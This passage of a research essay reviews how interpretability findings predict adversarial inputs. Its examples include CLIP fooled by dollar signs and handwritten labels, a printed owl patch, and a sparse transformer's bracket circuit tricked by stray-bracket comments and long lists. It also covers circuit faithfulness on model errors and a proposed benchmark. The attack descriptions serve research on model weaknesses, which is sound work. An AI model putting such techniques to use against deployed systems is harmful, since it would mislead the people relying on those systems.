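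The formulas are also rough descriptions. Formulas of up to ten concepts scored only 0.099 on average, compared with 0.059 for single concepts. The program counted a neuron as active only for the strongest 0.5 per cent of its activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, criticise this restriction and extend the method to weaker activations. A formula can therefore lead to a successful attack while leaving out most of what the neuron does. Mu and Andreas warn against treating the formulas as causal proof.

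Finding a weakness by these methods still requires a person to look through many neurons or cells. Casper and colleagues automated part of this work in *One Thing to Fool them All* (2021) by generating adversarial patches that look like recognisable objects. They printed one patch that looks like an owl and placed it near a pair of jeans. The patch changed the network's top prediction from "jean", with a probability of 0.98, to "loggerhead", a kind of turtle, with a probability of 0.93. They also used such patches to choose natural images to paste into other photographs.

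Here the search comes before the explanation, whereas a circuit-derived input requires the explanation first. The natural image still tests the explanation, because if a certain texture makes a patch work, a photograph of an object with that texture should work too. But the search has already shown which label the patch produces, so this prediction is less risky than the one about the baseball.

### Dollar signs and handwritten labels

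*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) studied CLIP, an OpenAI vision model trained on images paired with text. Many of CLIP's neurons respond to an idea in several forms. One responds to spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another, neuron 1330, responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *multimodal neurons*. The researchers added dollar signs to a picture of a dog, which made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank.

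OpenAI reported that photographs of handwritten text could often fool CLIP, so this attack needs only pen and paper. The Decoder describes an apple that CLIP classified as an iPod because of a note saying "iPod", and a dog that it classified as a pizza when the picture included the word "pizza".

Someone could think of the handwritten labels without knowing about neurons. According to the paper's credits, Alec Radford proposed text attacks after the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify images. Anyone who knew this could predict that the word "pizza" would produce the answer "pizza", whatever the mechanism. The dollar signs are a more specific test because they don't spell the name of the wrong answer.

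But the piggy bank result could also arise because CLIP associates dollar signs with money, and money with piggy banks, through many neurons, with no special role for neuron 1330. Ablating that neuron would help distinguish these explanations. If CLIP still classified the dog with dollar signs as a piggy bank, the attack would depend on something else. If CLIP classified it as a dog again while the "pizza" label still worked, that would support the explanation based on neuron 1330.

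### How a sparse transformer counts brackets

The image attacks used descriptions of single neurons or groups of similar activations. Gao and colleagues went further with their weight-sparse transformers, where they could trace how several parts work together and calculate when the result would be wrong.

They trained these models on Python code written by larger language models. After each training step, the program set all but the largest weights in every table to zero. The share of weights it kept began at 100 per cent and fell gradually, usually over the first half of training. A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary model of similar ability.

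The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible answers, and looked for the circuit in the model that does each one. Another training procedure chose which parts of the model to keep and fixed the rest at their average activations. It minimised a combination of the error and the number of parts kept, to find the smallest circuit it could with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86 per cent. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary transformer with the same overall loss. Deleting a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance on its task.

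*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, which was not true of the ordinary models it tested.

One task is to close a Python list. A flat list needs one closing square bracket, and a list inside another list needs two. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found works as follows:

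1. Every opening bracket activates a detector.
2. An attention head spreads its attention evenly over the text so far and averages the detector's activations. The result serves as a measure of depth.
3. A second head compares this measure with a fixed threshold. If it is high enough, the model writes two closing brackets.

The weakness is in the second step. An average depends on how much text there is, and it includes brackets that have nothing to do with the list. In a simplified version, the measure of depth is the number of opening brackets divided by the number of tokens. With an invented threshold of 0.1, the circuit gives these answers:

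| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 12 | 0.083 | One | One |
| Nested list | 2 | 12 | 0.167 | Two | Two |
| Flat list after a comment containing a bracket | 2 | 16 | 0.125 | Two | One |
| Long nested list | 2 | 24 | 0.083 | One | Two |
| Nested list after a long comment without brackets | 2 | 24 | 0.083 | One | Two |
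| Long nested list after a comment containing a bracket | 3 | 28 | 0.107 | Two | Two |

Gao and colleagues tested the mistakes in the third and fourth rows. When they put a comment that said "Don't get distracted", followed by an opening bracket, before a flat list of five numbers, the model closed the list with two brackets. They also gave the model nested lists with up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the measure of depth and the probability of the right answer fell, until the model preferred a single bracket. This happened in both the full model and the pruned circuit.

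Gao and colleagues illustrate the comment attack with one example and the other attack with a graph of list length. They give no failure rate over a large set of prompts, so the results show that the predicted mistakes occur but not how often.

Both predictions specify which wrong answer the model will give, and the two attacks push the model in opposite directions. We would not expect this if comments and long lists merely confused the model. The measured depth also falls, which is further evidence because it connects the mistake to the step that, according to the explanation, causes it.

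Ordinary transformers of similar ability failed on long lists too. Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness isn't peculiar to sparse models, and ordinary models may also average over brackets. But the shared failure is weak evidence of a shared circuit, because long lists may just be hard for small models whatever mechanism they use, and sparse and ordinary models tend to do badly on the same tokens anyway. The correlation between their losses on individual tokens is 0.93, almost the same as the 0.94 between two ordinary models that started from different random weights.

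The last two rows of the table suggest better tests. If the model averages over everything it has read, a long comment without brackets should cause the same mistake as a long list. More surprisingly, a comment with a stray bracket should correct the answer for a long nested list. If long or odd inputs simply confused the model, the comment should make the answer worse. An ordinary transformer that showed both effects would be much more likely to share the mechanism.

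Gao and colleagues are less sure of their explanation of another circuit, which records whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code gives it a value, and a later head uses the name to find that place again. If the code first made `current` a set and later a string, both places would carry the same name, and the explanation doesn't cover what would happen then. Trying to design an adversarial input exposes this gap, which the researchers would have to fill before they could predict the model's answer.

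### Mistakes in arithmetic and Python

The Pizza account of modular addition also predicted mistakes, but they appeared only after Zhong and colleagues had cut the network down to a single circle. With $p = 59$ and a frequency of 1, for example, the scores for two numbers that differ by 29 are only 0.027 times as large as those for two equal numbers, so small inaccuracies elsewhere can determine the answer. No pair of numbers would have fooled the unedited network, because its other circles make up for the weak one. A correct explanation can therefore predict where one part of a mechanism fails without giving us an input that fools the whole network.

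Larger language models do make arithmetic mistakes, and some explanations imply which ones. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Bertolazzi and colleagues, who found that models often accept wrong solutions because they check whether the stated numbers match instead of checking the calculation. If so, a model should accept "5 + 3 = 9, so the answer is 9" more readily than "5 + 3 = 9, so the answer is 8", although the sum is wrong in both.

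Zhang and colleagues asked whether circuits that reproduce a model's right answers also reproduce its mistakes. One test used a small transformer that completes Python documentation. The model reads a function's definition and a partial description of its arguments, then must choose the next argument's name from 14 candidates. It got 3,536 of 10,000 prompts wrong. Other researchers had identified eight attention heads as the circuit for this task.

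With all other heads fixed at their average outputs, this circuit gave the same answer as the full model on 77.1 per cent of the prompts the model got right, but on only 35.8 per cent of those it got wrong. The circuit explains the model's correct answers better than its mistakes, so someone who designed adversarial inputs from these eight heads alone would risk predicting the wrong mistakes.

Such a gap can arise partly because mistakes are often close calls, where a small difference between circuit and model is enough to change the answer. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing mistakes with right answers that were equally close. The gap shrank in several other tasks but persisted in most of the comparisons on Python documentation. A circuit of 500 connections that a program found had no such gap, matching 65.6 per cent of the right answers and 69.4 per cent of the mistakes. It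 reproduced many more of the mistakes than the eight heads did, but fewer of the right answers.

Zhang and colleagues looked for what was missing from a published circuit in GPT-2 small that identifies who receives something in a sentence. On new prompts, the circuit reproduced only 14.2 per cent of the model's mistakes. Restoring 63 omitted combinations of attention head and position raised this to 75.1 per cent, while agreement on right answers fell only from 99.3 to 98.9 per cent. With random additions of the same kind, the circuit never reproduced more than 41.3 per cent of the mistakes.

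The restored heads carried information that the original explanation left out, such as the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced the information from the object's position with what it would have been if the object were "snack", the extended circuit no longer made 107 of the 137 mistakes it had newly reproduced. This suggests that adversarial inputs for the full model could be designed by keeping the names and changing what one person gives the other. The published explanation would not have suggested this method because it covers only the names and their order.

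### Fooling networks as a benchmark

Casper has argued that researchers should judge interpretability tools by what engineers can do with them, and he includes designing adversarial inputs among the useful tests. Judges only have to check whether the network gives the predicted wrong answer, so they don't need to agree on what a satisfying explanation looks like. Researchers can also compare several tools on the same network, which makes it harder to present one well-chosen example as evidence that a method works.

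One reply is that such a benchmark rewards finding flaws over describing how a network normally works. A complete explanation of the unedited Pizza network would earn nothing, because no pair of numbers makes it answer wrongly, but a vague description such as "this network associates noodles with woks" would earn a point.

A benchmark that counted successful attacks would also favour methods that explain nothing. Carter and colleagues acknowledge that patches from a gradient search fool networks far more reliably than their own pasted objects, and that a different approach would probably be better for finding weaknesses systematically. Their pasted-object patches are interesting because people designed them from an understanding of the network, which a success rate doesn't measure.

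The benchmark could score predictions instead of attacks. Each competitor would predict the network's answers to a set of unusual inputs before anyone ran the network on them. Only some of the inputs should fool the network. For the bracket circuit, the set could include long nested lists with and without a stray bracket in a comment. A competitor who knew only that long lists cause trouble would get many of the lists with the stray bracket wrong.

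Adding ordinary inputs would also give credit for describing normal operation. Zhang and colleagues recommend reporting a circuit's agreement with the model separately for right and wrong answers, and requiring the circuit to give the same wrong answer as the model. They regard this test of an explanation as necessary but not sufficient. If the people who wrote an explanation also chose the test inputs, they could leave out cases it doesn't cover, so someone else should choose the inputs after the explanation is final.
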